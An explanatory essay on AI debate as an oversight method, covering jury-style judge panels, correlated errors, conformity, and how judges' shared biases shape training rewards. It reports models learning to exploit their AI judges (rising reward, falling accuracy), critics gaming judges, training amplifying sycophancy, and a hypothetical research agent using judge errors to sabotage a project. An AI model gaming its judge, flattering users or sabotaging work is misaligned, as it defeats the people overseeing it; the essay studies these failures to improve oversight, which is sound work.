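If each judge is right 60% of the time, a panel of three is 4.8 points more accurate than a single judge when nobody copies, and 1.2 points more accurate when each later judge copies the first half the time. If each judge is right 45% of the time, copying slightly improves the panel's accuracy, because a single judge is then more accurate than three independent ones. These results are the same whether the later judges copy out of courtesy or because they trust the first speaker.

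### Mistakes that judges share

A secret ballot prevents judges from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Judges of AI debate all read the same transcript, so they all see any fluent but false claim it contains.

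Suppose that in 80% of debates each judge has a 70% chance of being right, and that in the other 20% a misleading argument cuts the chance to 20%. (These figures are invented.) Each judge is right 60% of the time on average, and a panel of three is right 64.8% of the time. But a very large panel approaches 80% instead of 100%, because it gets nearly all the debates with the misleading argument wrong. If debaters then learn to use that argument in 60% of debates, a single judge is right 40% of the time and a panel of three only 37.6%.

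In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the AISI cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and suggested "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate, as a partial remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes random noise, which more sampling can reduce, from systematic error, which needs a separate solution.

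Carro and colleagues discuss a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata that develops the idea. The paper leaves open how a jury should use its members' confidence, how diverse it should be, whether it should deliberate, and whether it should mix people with AI judges. Diversity seems the most important of these if debaters are searching for weaknesses in the judges, because an argument that fools a chemist may not fool a lawyer.

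Concern for appearances can bias all the judges on a panel in the same direction. If three judges work for a manager who prefers answer A and will see how each of them voted, all three may lean towards A even if they never see one another's votes. Hiding the votes from colleagues does not remove this bias, and neither does adding a fourth judge who works for the same manager.

AI judges show how much shared error can cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. To find how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

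n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine AI judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. It was right on 72.0% of the questions, while its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected by chance. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79 independent votes, so people may gain more from a panel than AI judges do, at least when they answer separately.

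Panels built from copies of one model can be even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges based on the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

### What happened when people voted or talked

Carro and colleagues formed the groups in their voting condition after collecting the data, so the members never acted as a group. The researchers put together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes from before and after it. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) afterwards.

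They also weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one person who was 90% confident could outvote two who were each 40% confident. The weighted vote was right in 33 groups (45.8%) before the debate and 47 (65.3%) afterwards. Both increases were statistically significant (*p* = .028).

Most of the rise from 43.1% to 62.5% comes from debate rather than voting, since both figures are majority votes. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Condorcet's formula gives about 63% for three independent judges with that accuracy, which is close to the observed 62.5%, so voting probably added about four points. This estimate is rough because there were only 72 groups, and the advantage of weighting over simple voting after the debate comes from two groups.

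The individual answers give some support for weighting by confidence. Among people who had read a debate, those who reported at least 85% confidence afterwards were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all debate readers. But they reported their confidence privately on a survey form. In front of colleagues, a judge may overstate it to look competent or understate it to seem modest, and the weights would then partly reflect how judges want to look. AISI also suggests giving less weight to raters whose confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy in the past. That would discourage bluffing, but it requires questions with known answers.

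In another experiment, groups of two to four judges read the debate and then joined a text chat, without being told who or what the others were. A researcher acted as a neutral coordinator, posted prepared prompts to encourage everyone to take part, and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. The judges then returned to the survey and gave their final answers alone.

| 127 judges in discussion groups | Right | Average confidence |
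|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 66 (52.0%) | 56 |
| After the debate | 80 (63.0%) | 66 |
| After the discussion | 79 (62.2%) | 71 |

The debate moved 21 people from the wrong answer to the right one and 7 from right to wrong. The discussion moved 6 people to the right answer and 7 to the wrong one, so accuracy barely changed, but it made judges more confident, much as consultancy had.

Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answers during the discussion, so these groups show little sign of pressure to conform. The judges had little reason to feel any, since they were strangers in a brief chat, nobody had to reach agreement, and the others never saw their final answers. Any judge who had gone along with the group for show could still give their real answer on the survey form. The experiment therefore fairly tests whether discussion changes what people believe, but it can't show what they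 would have said in an open vote. The published figures don't show how many of the 13 were in a minority.

In a hybrid version, each person chatted with two AI models assigned to argue for opposite answers, in messages of up to 50 words. Accuracy among the 105 people rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change. The opposing assignments made the discussion resemble a second debate. But when the models gave their own verdicts, they chose the same answer in about a third of the groups, so they could still outvote the person.

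### AI judges that conform without a reputation

Carro and colleagues found the clearest conformity among AI judges. They made panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and instructed each copy to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. Two copies held one belief and the third held the other. The judges read the debate and gave an answer, then shared their main points, replied to one another and gave a final verdict.

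| | Minority judges who switched | Majority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement required | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Agreement required | 53.8% | 5.1% |

Something other than fear of embarrassment can evidently make a minority give way like this. If the judges were people, we might suspect that they gave way to save face, but Claude has no evident reputation among copies of itself, no job to lose and no colleagues to face the next day.

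A judge in the minority may treat the other votes as evidence. If three judges are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a judge who votes A and then learns that both colleagues voted B should conclude that B has a 60% chance of being right, and switch. The judges in the majority have no such reason to switch, so a panel of people who cared only about the truth would also show more switching in the minority. If one colleague had copied the other, their votes would count as one and the chance would be 50%, so a sensible judge would want to know how they had reached their answers. Agreement between copies of one model is especially weak evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

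Instructions are another possible cause. When agreement was required, the prompt included the instruction "you should all agree on the same statement", which the judges could follow only if somebody switched. The rise from 25.1% to 53.8% may therefore be largely obedience. AI models also learn from human writing and human approval, so they may imitate the way people politely give in, even without having any face to save.

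To show that human judges switch votes to save face, researchers would need to find that judges who hear the same arguments switch more often when colleagues can see their votes. Finding that judges in the minority switch more often than those in the majority would not be enough.

Requiring agreement also made the AI panels less accurate. The share of correct verdicts fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion, mainly in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. However, the researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, while 24 went from a correct majority to a wrong or missing verdict. Failure to agree may explain much of the drop in accuracy.

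In seven-judge panels made from one model, 16.5% of minority judges who held the correct answer gave it up, compared with 8.6% of those who held a wrong one. In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% giving up a correct answer and 27.8% a wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy in these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers varied the models and personas together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Discussion does not reliably help AI judges, though. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that debate among AI judges amplified their biases, including the tendency to follow a popular answer.

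### Ballots and private verdicts in juries

Juries offer closer evidence about people because jurors hear two sides and then have to agree face to face. In *The effects of jury size and polling method* (Kerr and MacCoun, 1985), 612 undergraduates deliberated on nine armed robbery cases in groups of 3, 6 or 12. Some groups voted by secret written ballot and others by a show of hands. Larger groups deadlocked more often. In close cases, juries of typical size were less likely to deadlock if they used secret ballots.

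The show of hands produced more deadlocks, but it should have produced fewer if it mainly pressured people to join the majority. A likely explanation is public commitment. Someone who has raised a hand for acquittal in front of eleven people has to back down visibly to change sides, whereas someone who wrote "not guilty" on a slip of paper can write "guilty" on the next one without anybody knowing. Open voting may therefore push people towards the majority before they have taken a position and discourage them from changing it afterwards.

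The university course notes *Jury Performance* associate secret ballots with more deadlocks, not fewer. Both observations could be accurate if juries tend to choose secret ballots when they are already badly divided. The experiment is better evidence of the ballot's own effect, but it measured whether juries agreed, not whether their verdicts were correct.

AI debate can avoid some of this pressure because a panel doesn't have to be unanimous. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each debater according to its share of an AI judge's votes, and a company could do the same with the votes of a human panel. A lone dissenter would then not prolong the session for the other judges.

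Surveys of real jurors suggest that verdicts can hide disagreement. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, used questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors who had served in serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Each juror was asked what the verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury". In 38% of juries, at least one juror's own verdict conflicted with the jury's overall verdict. The figure was 54% when the jurors' answers were compared with the jury's final vote instead.

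This comes close to measuring the gap between a public verdict and a private belief. But Waters and Hans point out that some jurors may have answered with the opinion they held before deliberating, or with what they would have decided if they could ignore the judge's instructions on the law. Some dissenters also held out openly and prevented a verdict, so they weren't hiding their disagreement. And a juror may give in because the others seem better informed, or just to finish.

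The first vote usually predicted the verdict. When a large majority favoured conviction on the first ballot, 89% of juries convicted, and when a large majority favoured acquittal, 87% acquitted. Conformity could explain this, but so could strong evidence, which would produce both a lopsided first vote and a matching verdict. Still, 24% of jurors reported changing their minds during deliberation.

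### Who gets heard

Jurors don't have equal influence. In the 1950s, the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues ran mock juries with people drawn from real jury pools, and found that those with higher-status occupations talked more and had more influence. *Jury Performance* reports that men generally tend to speak more than women, and that jurors of higher socioeconomic status tend to participate more.

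Deferring to a high-status judge does no harm if higher-status judges are more accurate. Suppose a senior judge is right 70% of the time and two junior judges are each right 60% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right 69.6% of the time, so the panel loses nothing if the junior judges always follow the senior one. But if the senior judge is also right only 60% of the time, the panel loses the 4.8-point gain from having three independent judges when the junior ones follow. A job title or a confident manner is weak evidence that someone can spot a false argument about an unfamiliar subject.

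Status also makes disagreement riskier. Politeness theory predicts that a junior judge will hesitate to contradict a senior one whose opinion affects the junior judge's next contract, even after noticing a fabricated quotation. Having junior judges speak first would help, as would circulating written reasons without names. Neither the jury research nor the theory shows how many verdicts these measures would change.

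### When discussion helps

Experiments in which groups estimate a number seem to give conflicting evidence about whether people should communicate at all. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let some of them see the others' estimates before answering again. The estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The group lost the variety that lets individual errors cancel out, and its members had more reason to feel confident.

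Joaquín Navajas and colleagues found a result more favourable to discussion in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). They asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an estimate. The average of as few as four group estimates was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Carro and colleagues note that one minute of discussion was enough to produce this improvement.

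Lorenz's participants saw one another's numbers without the reasons behind them, so they could copy an answer but couldn't check it, whereas Navajas's participants could explain how they had reached their answers. Navajas's groups also worked separately, so an error that spread through one group didn't reach the others. For AI debate, this suggests splitting fifteen judges into five panels of three that don't communicate, then combining the panels' verdicts.

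Discussion may not help as much in AI debate. People guessing the height of a tower bring different knowledge, such as the number of floors in a building they know. Carro and colleagues' judges knew little about subjects like mirror-image molecules and had all just read the same transcript, which may be why discussion didn't help them. It should be more useful when judges have different expertise or have each checked a different part of the debaters' evidence. Small shifts towards the truth can also improve an average guess, but they don't improve a two-way verdict unless a judge switches sides.

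### Choosing a voting procedure

A panel could vote secretly before any discussion, reveal all votes at the same time, or discuss the debate and then vote secretly. These steps deal with different problems, and a panel can combine them.

| Procedure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secret first vote | Copying the first speaker | Judges can't learn from colleagues, and may cling to a first impression |
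| Simultaneous reveal | Waiting to see how others vote | Each judge now has a public position to defend |
| Discussion, then a secret final vote | Having to hold out or back down in public | A persuasive colleague can spread a mistake |

The secret first vote has the strongest evidence behind it. Deutsch and Gerard found that writing an answer down first sharply reduced conformity, even when nobody else would read it. Most of the gain from Carro and colleagues' panels also appeared before any discussion. A panel with no time for discussion can just count these votes.

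A simultaneous reveal removes the advantage of speaking first, but a judge who knows that the votes will soon be public can still guess what colleagues will say and vote to match. The reveal also publicly commits judges to their votes, which may have caused deadlocks in Kerr and MacCoun's close cases. A coordinator can get most of the benefit of a reveal by announcing that the panel is split and reading out the reasons for each side without naming the judges.

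A secret final vote after the discussion lets a judge change sides without admitting a mistake, or keep an unpopular answer without annoying anyone. If the other judges talk someone out of a correct answer, a record of the votes cast before the discussion would at least show the change. If a panel moves from 2–1 for A to 3–0 for B, someone should ask which argument changed the two judges' minds.

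Votes are hard to keep secret on a small panel. If three people vote and the result is B, a judge who voted A knows that both colleagues voted B, even if nobody publishes the count. Larger panels hide individual votes better, as does combining the votes of several panels before announcing a result, but an employer who can read the platform's records can still see how each judge voted.

Researchers could measure the effect of colleagues as an audience by changing only the final ballot. They would collect secret first votes, form panels that are split two to one, let each panel discuss the debate, and assign half the panels to a show of hands and half to a secret ballot. They would then compare how often the judge in the minority joins the majority. If a quarter do so under the secret ballot, the same share as among Carro and colleagues' AI judges when they didn't have to agree, detecting an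 increase of 8.6 percentage points under open voting would take about 436 panels per condition, or some 2,600 people in all. Detecting an increase of 20 points would take only 86 panels per condition. The judges would have to know before the discussion whether the final vote will be open or secret, because someone who expects a show of hands may start to give way during the discussion.

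## What training does with a shared error in verdicts

A bias that all the judges share remains even with a larger panel or a secret ballot. It makes a single decision somewhat less accurate. When the verdicts are used as the reward in training, debaters can also learn, over thousands of debates, which answers judges are comfortable giving.

### Random mistakes and a shared lean

Suppose an honest debater's better arguments give it an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of its odds of winning. Its chance of winning is then

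P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62%

Now suppose the other answer would help the judge save face, perhaps because the judge's manager has endorsed it, and that this reduces the honest debater's advantage by 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.15. Its win rate falls from 62% to about 54%. The 0.5 is invented, and the 0.35 is based on a different effect rather than a measurement of face saving. It lowers the win rate by about as much as Liu and colleagues' rewording shifted verdicts (8.6 points).

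Random mistakes weaken the training signal for honesty but don't reverse it. If judges tossed a coin in 20% of debates, the honest debater would still win 60% of all debates, and if they tossed one in 90%, it would win 51%. Training would still favour honesty, and running more debates would make up for the noise. It wouldn't correct a shared lean, though, because the honest debater would still win 54% and researchers would only measure that figure more precisely.

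| Lean towards the face-saving answer | Honest debater wins | Debates needed to show which side is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | about 130 |
| 0.35 | 53.7% | about 1,400 |
| 0.60 | 47.5% | about 3,100 |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a lean of 0.35, honesty is still the better strategy, but this is about eleven times harder to detect. Training favors dishonesty only when the lean exceeds the advantage from the evidence, as in the last row.

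Not every judge has to lean. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the average as

p = p₀ + f · δ

where *p₀* is the win rate without the lean, *f* is the share of verdicts it affects and *δ* is the size of the shift. If a manager watches half of the judges and only those judges lean, the honest debater wins 58%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote about raters under stress and have not yet run the audit they propose, but the arithmetic applies to any shift.

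Shared working conditions can make a lean harder to detect without making it smaller. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between verdicts within each group is 0.1. They provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. A company might therefore fail to detect a lean that still affects its training.

The effect of training depends largely on whether judges favour an answer or a way of arguing. If they favour courtesy, both debaters can learn to be courteous, the two bonuses cancel, and the honest debater wins 62% again. But if only one answer spares the judge embarrassment, the debater with the other answer can't get that bonus. In the original game, where debaters choose their own answers, a strong enough preference could lead both to choose the face-saving one, leaving nobody to argue against it.

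### From a small lean to a common behaviour

A company that trains a model to predict verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, can use its predictions as a reward. Training methods usually also penalise an AI for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the AI gives one answer instead of another by

e^(Δr / λ)

where *Δr* is the difference in reward between the two answers and *λ* is the strength of the penalty.

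Suppose an AI initially gives the honest answer and the face-saving answer equally often, and *λ* is 0.1. If the predictor has learned the honest answer's full advantage of 0.5, training moves the odds to 148 to 1 in favor of the honest answer, and the AI gives the face-saving answer less than 1% of the time. If the advantage is only 0.15, the odds are 4.5 to 1, and the AI gives the face-saving answer 18% of the time. With the larger lean of 0.60, that share is 73%. Halving the penalty makes training stronger, which helps only when the evidence outweighs the lean. The 18% falls to 5%, but the 73% rises to 88%.

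Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result for AI systems that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections. They tested this on factual questions with a user's mistaken opinion added. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set produced more agreement, and on the others it produced less.

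They conjecture that raters may favour answers that feel "face-saving" for the user, or may simply share the user's misconception. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The first is only loosely related to the audience effect, because the rater is protecting the user's face and may not be observed.

How strongly judges prefer an answer matters as well as how often they prefer it. Suppose judges slightly prefer the agreeable answer to a correction (55% to 45%) in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds for the agreeable answer is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11, so under Shapira and colleagues' assumptions the learned reward favours the correction. A few strong rejections of a false answer can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for it.

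### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge as an oracle, a source that answers any question put to it. Fully evaluating a claim would mean breaking it into many small questions, putting all of them to the oracle and combining the answers. That would take too much work, so the debaters follow one path through the questions, and the judge answers only at the end of it.

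If the oracle always gives the face-saving answer to a question, asking again doesn't help, and the evaluation has to reach the truth through other questions. Irving assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

To cope with this, Irving adds a rule to a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may declare the judge's answers untrustworthy on up to a fraction *ε* of questions and choose those answers himself. If both debaters have unlimited reasoning power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions.

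Suppose Alice claims that a drug works. If her case depends on whether patients who dropped out distorted one trial, Bob can overwrite the judge's answer to that question and win. If she also has a second trial without dropouts and good laboratory evidence, Bob has to discredit all three lines of evidence within his allowance. The rule protects against false conclusions, but it also rejects some true claims that have only one line of support.

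Errors caused by an audience may fit this model quite well. Irving suspects that debaters with limited computing power could guard only against errors that have a compact description. "Questions whose true answer would embarrass the judge's employer" is one such description, and Bob could use it if he knew who the employer was.

Irving acknowledges that the fraction *ε* in the model depends on which questions one counts. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, and the questions they get wrong all concern the employer's products. If trained debaters steer half of their disputes to those questions, the judge is wrong on half of the questions that decide debates. An error rate measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate on the other. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but may not know the mix of questions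 people ordinarily ask.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could establish *ε* by experiment when many questions have no known answer. Irving replied that more expert teams with more time can sometimes produce better answers, which gives some idea of the error rate. This works only if the better-resourced team doesn't share the judges' lean, and a team with the same employer as the judges might. As a fallback, Irving suggested raising *ε* until the procedure stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly, but conceded that this "isn't amazing". It sets *ε* by what is useful, and the judges' real error rate may be higher.

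Dai also offered an analogy with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to one dispute are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his allowance. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the oracle. The analogy assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question, as he does in the more detailed version of Irving's procedure. Irving's reply addressed the choice of *ε* but not the analogy, so it is unclear how many useful claims could still be defended under the rule.

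Roger Dearnaley objected that human error needs a much richer theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and some of these conditions cause scattered errors while others bias judgments in one direction. Being watched by a manager could be added to the list. Irving's assumption covers errors from any cause, so the objection doesn't refute it, but it suggests a way to relax it. The model is for errors whose locations are unknown, and Irving hopes that other means can handle those whose locations are known. An audience experiment that found where judges are biased would make the locations of some errors known.

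### Good human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that debate training could teach the agent to be honest, and that continued training could keep it honest during use.

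The argument requires good human input, but only systematic errors are a concern, because random ones are expected to "wash out over the course of training". People can't judge every debate, so the training uses a simulated judge. The developer has to show that human verdicts have limited systematic error and that the simulation stays close to those verdicts. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the simulation differs from them on 2%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 5%.

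Improving the simulation addresses only the second requirement. A perfect simulation of judges who favour their employer would also favour the employer, and it would pass every test that compares it with those judges.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. In other fields, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they say nobody yet knows how small the systematic error must be.

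An invented example shows why the amount of error matters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs 30 bad ones to sabotage a research project. At an error rate of 1%, one would expect 10 bad actions, which is too few. If a shared bias among the judges raised the error rate to 4%, one would expect 40, which is enough. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the agent uses every error to cause harm.

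They restrict the agent to AI research and exclude value judgements, partly because they expect less human bias there. That may reduce moral and political pressure on judges, but not necessarily pressure from colleagues. Irving says in a forum comment that many organisations plan to use such methods for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A judge who rejects a colleague's promising scheme disappoints the whole team. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If judges are reluctant to disappoint their team, those mistakes would include flaws in schemes the team hopes will work.

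### What training experiments with AI judges found

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model wrote a solution and the judge assessed it. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge assessed it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

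Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the AI judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Accuracy reached a higher peak with a critic and stayed there.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point gain is modest. The stability matters more, because a company without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so needs a method that stays reliable if training runs too long.

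Kenton and colleagues also weakened the AI judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. Its verdicts then deteriorated faster, but letting the solver answer the critic restored the solver's accuracy to nearly the level reached in debate with the stronger judge. This is encouraging for people who judge systems more capable than themselves.

The critic also learned to exploit the AI judge. In early runs it won nearly every debate, until the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless designers restrict the players. However, a critique that short may be unable to explain a subtle error.

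Results elsewhere are mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), solvers became more accurate but the critic exploited the AI judge more. They attribute the difference partly to an easier task that the starting model had almost mastered. Earlier, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that debate training raised an AI judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but consultancy training produced no such gain.

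*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training, but explains why accepting a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a correct one. The system misses a reward when an AI judge rejects a correct answer, but training reinforces flawed reasoning when the judge accepts a wrong one. A critic improved verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly by reducing wrong acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 points. If human judges are lenient with a system that their colleagues built, they will accept more wrong answers.

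AI judges have no career or standing to protect, so they cannot show an effect of human face concerns. These experiments show that training can find and magnify a judge's predictable errors, and that an opponent can sometimes limit the damage. They don't show whether people make such errors when someone is watching, which would have to be tested with people. To test the effect of training, researchers could plant a known lean in an AI judge, for example by adding 0.35 to the log-odds of one side, and measure how much of it debaters learn to exploit.

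Human judges may also seldom provide the reward. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that people can't keep up with AI tasks that run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They expect people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead. The social pressure would then fall on the auditors. For example, an auditor who found that the AI judge favoured the company's own model would have to report it to the people who built both.

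### Safeguards and their costs

Five safeguards might reduce the lean in verdicts from single judges. The closest evidence comes partly from AI debate and partly from other settings.

| Safeguard | In AI debate | In other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised transcripts | Used by Michael and colleagues, with no comparison group | Tested on peer reviewers' names and on labels for human and AI advice |
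| Neutral wording | Related limits on format and length tested with an AI judge | – |
| Hidden earlier verdicts | Used by Carro and colleagues before discussion, with no comparison group | Related tests with judgments of lines and televised debates |
| Justifying the process | Required explanations compared only roughly, by Recchia and colleagues | Tested in accountability experiments |
| Audits against known answers | Used to measure accuracy, but not to detect an audience effect | – |

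Anonymising a transcript can hide which company's model is arguing, so the judge doesn't know whom a verdict would disappoint. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge loses little useful information, because the model's name doesn't help show which copy is right. Anonymising the transcript won't help when the question is about the company's product. Hiding the judge's name from the developers protects the judge even then, but the judge may make less effort, since peer reviewers spent longer on their reports when more people could identify them. A permanent pseudonym would let a company score each judge's accuracy while keeping the judge's name from the developers.

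A separate model could rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain, neutral style. This would remove some of the advantage of flattery, but it could also blur an important distinction or introduce an error. Asking the debaters to write neutrally may not be enough. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward. When they trained solvers without a critic and required them to work in numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. Neutral wording also wouldn't help if judges are biased towards the answer itself.

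Debaters can't see which point still troubles a judge if the platform hides the judge's earlier estimates from them. This may not matter much, since Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. The platform can still record the estimates for researchers.

If judges have to justify how they reached a verdict rather than the verdict itself, the company has to pay somebody to read their explanations, and judges may still write what pleases that reader. A reviewer from outside the company who sees the reasons but not the verdict would reduce this risk, though the reasons often reveal the verdict.

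Overall accuracy can hide the lean, so an audit against known answers has to test for it directly. In the logistic example, a judge is right 70% of the time when the true answer is also the face-saving one and 54% when it isn't. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the judge is right 62% of the time overall, almost exactly as often as a judge with no lean. Comparing about 135 verdicts on each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the 16-point gap.

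The audit questions must also carry the same social risk as the real ones, because a judge who readily contradicts a manager about arithmetic may not do so about the manager's own project. Another use of known answers is to train judges, as *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes for judges who work with a fixed group of debaters. This training could correct a bias in their verdicts, but judges may need retraining as the debaters change.

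If an audit finds a bias in the verdicts, a company could subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but they haven't tested it in training. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. For face saving, the correction would need a detector that recognises which answer the judge would find easier to give. If the detector made predictable mistakes, the debaters could learn to exploit those instead. Shapira and colleagues also suggest having someone other than the author of a question rate the answers. This is cheaper, but it only removes the rater's attachment to their own opinion, and the rater may still worry about what a manager will think of the verdict.
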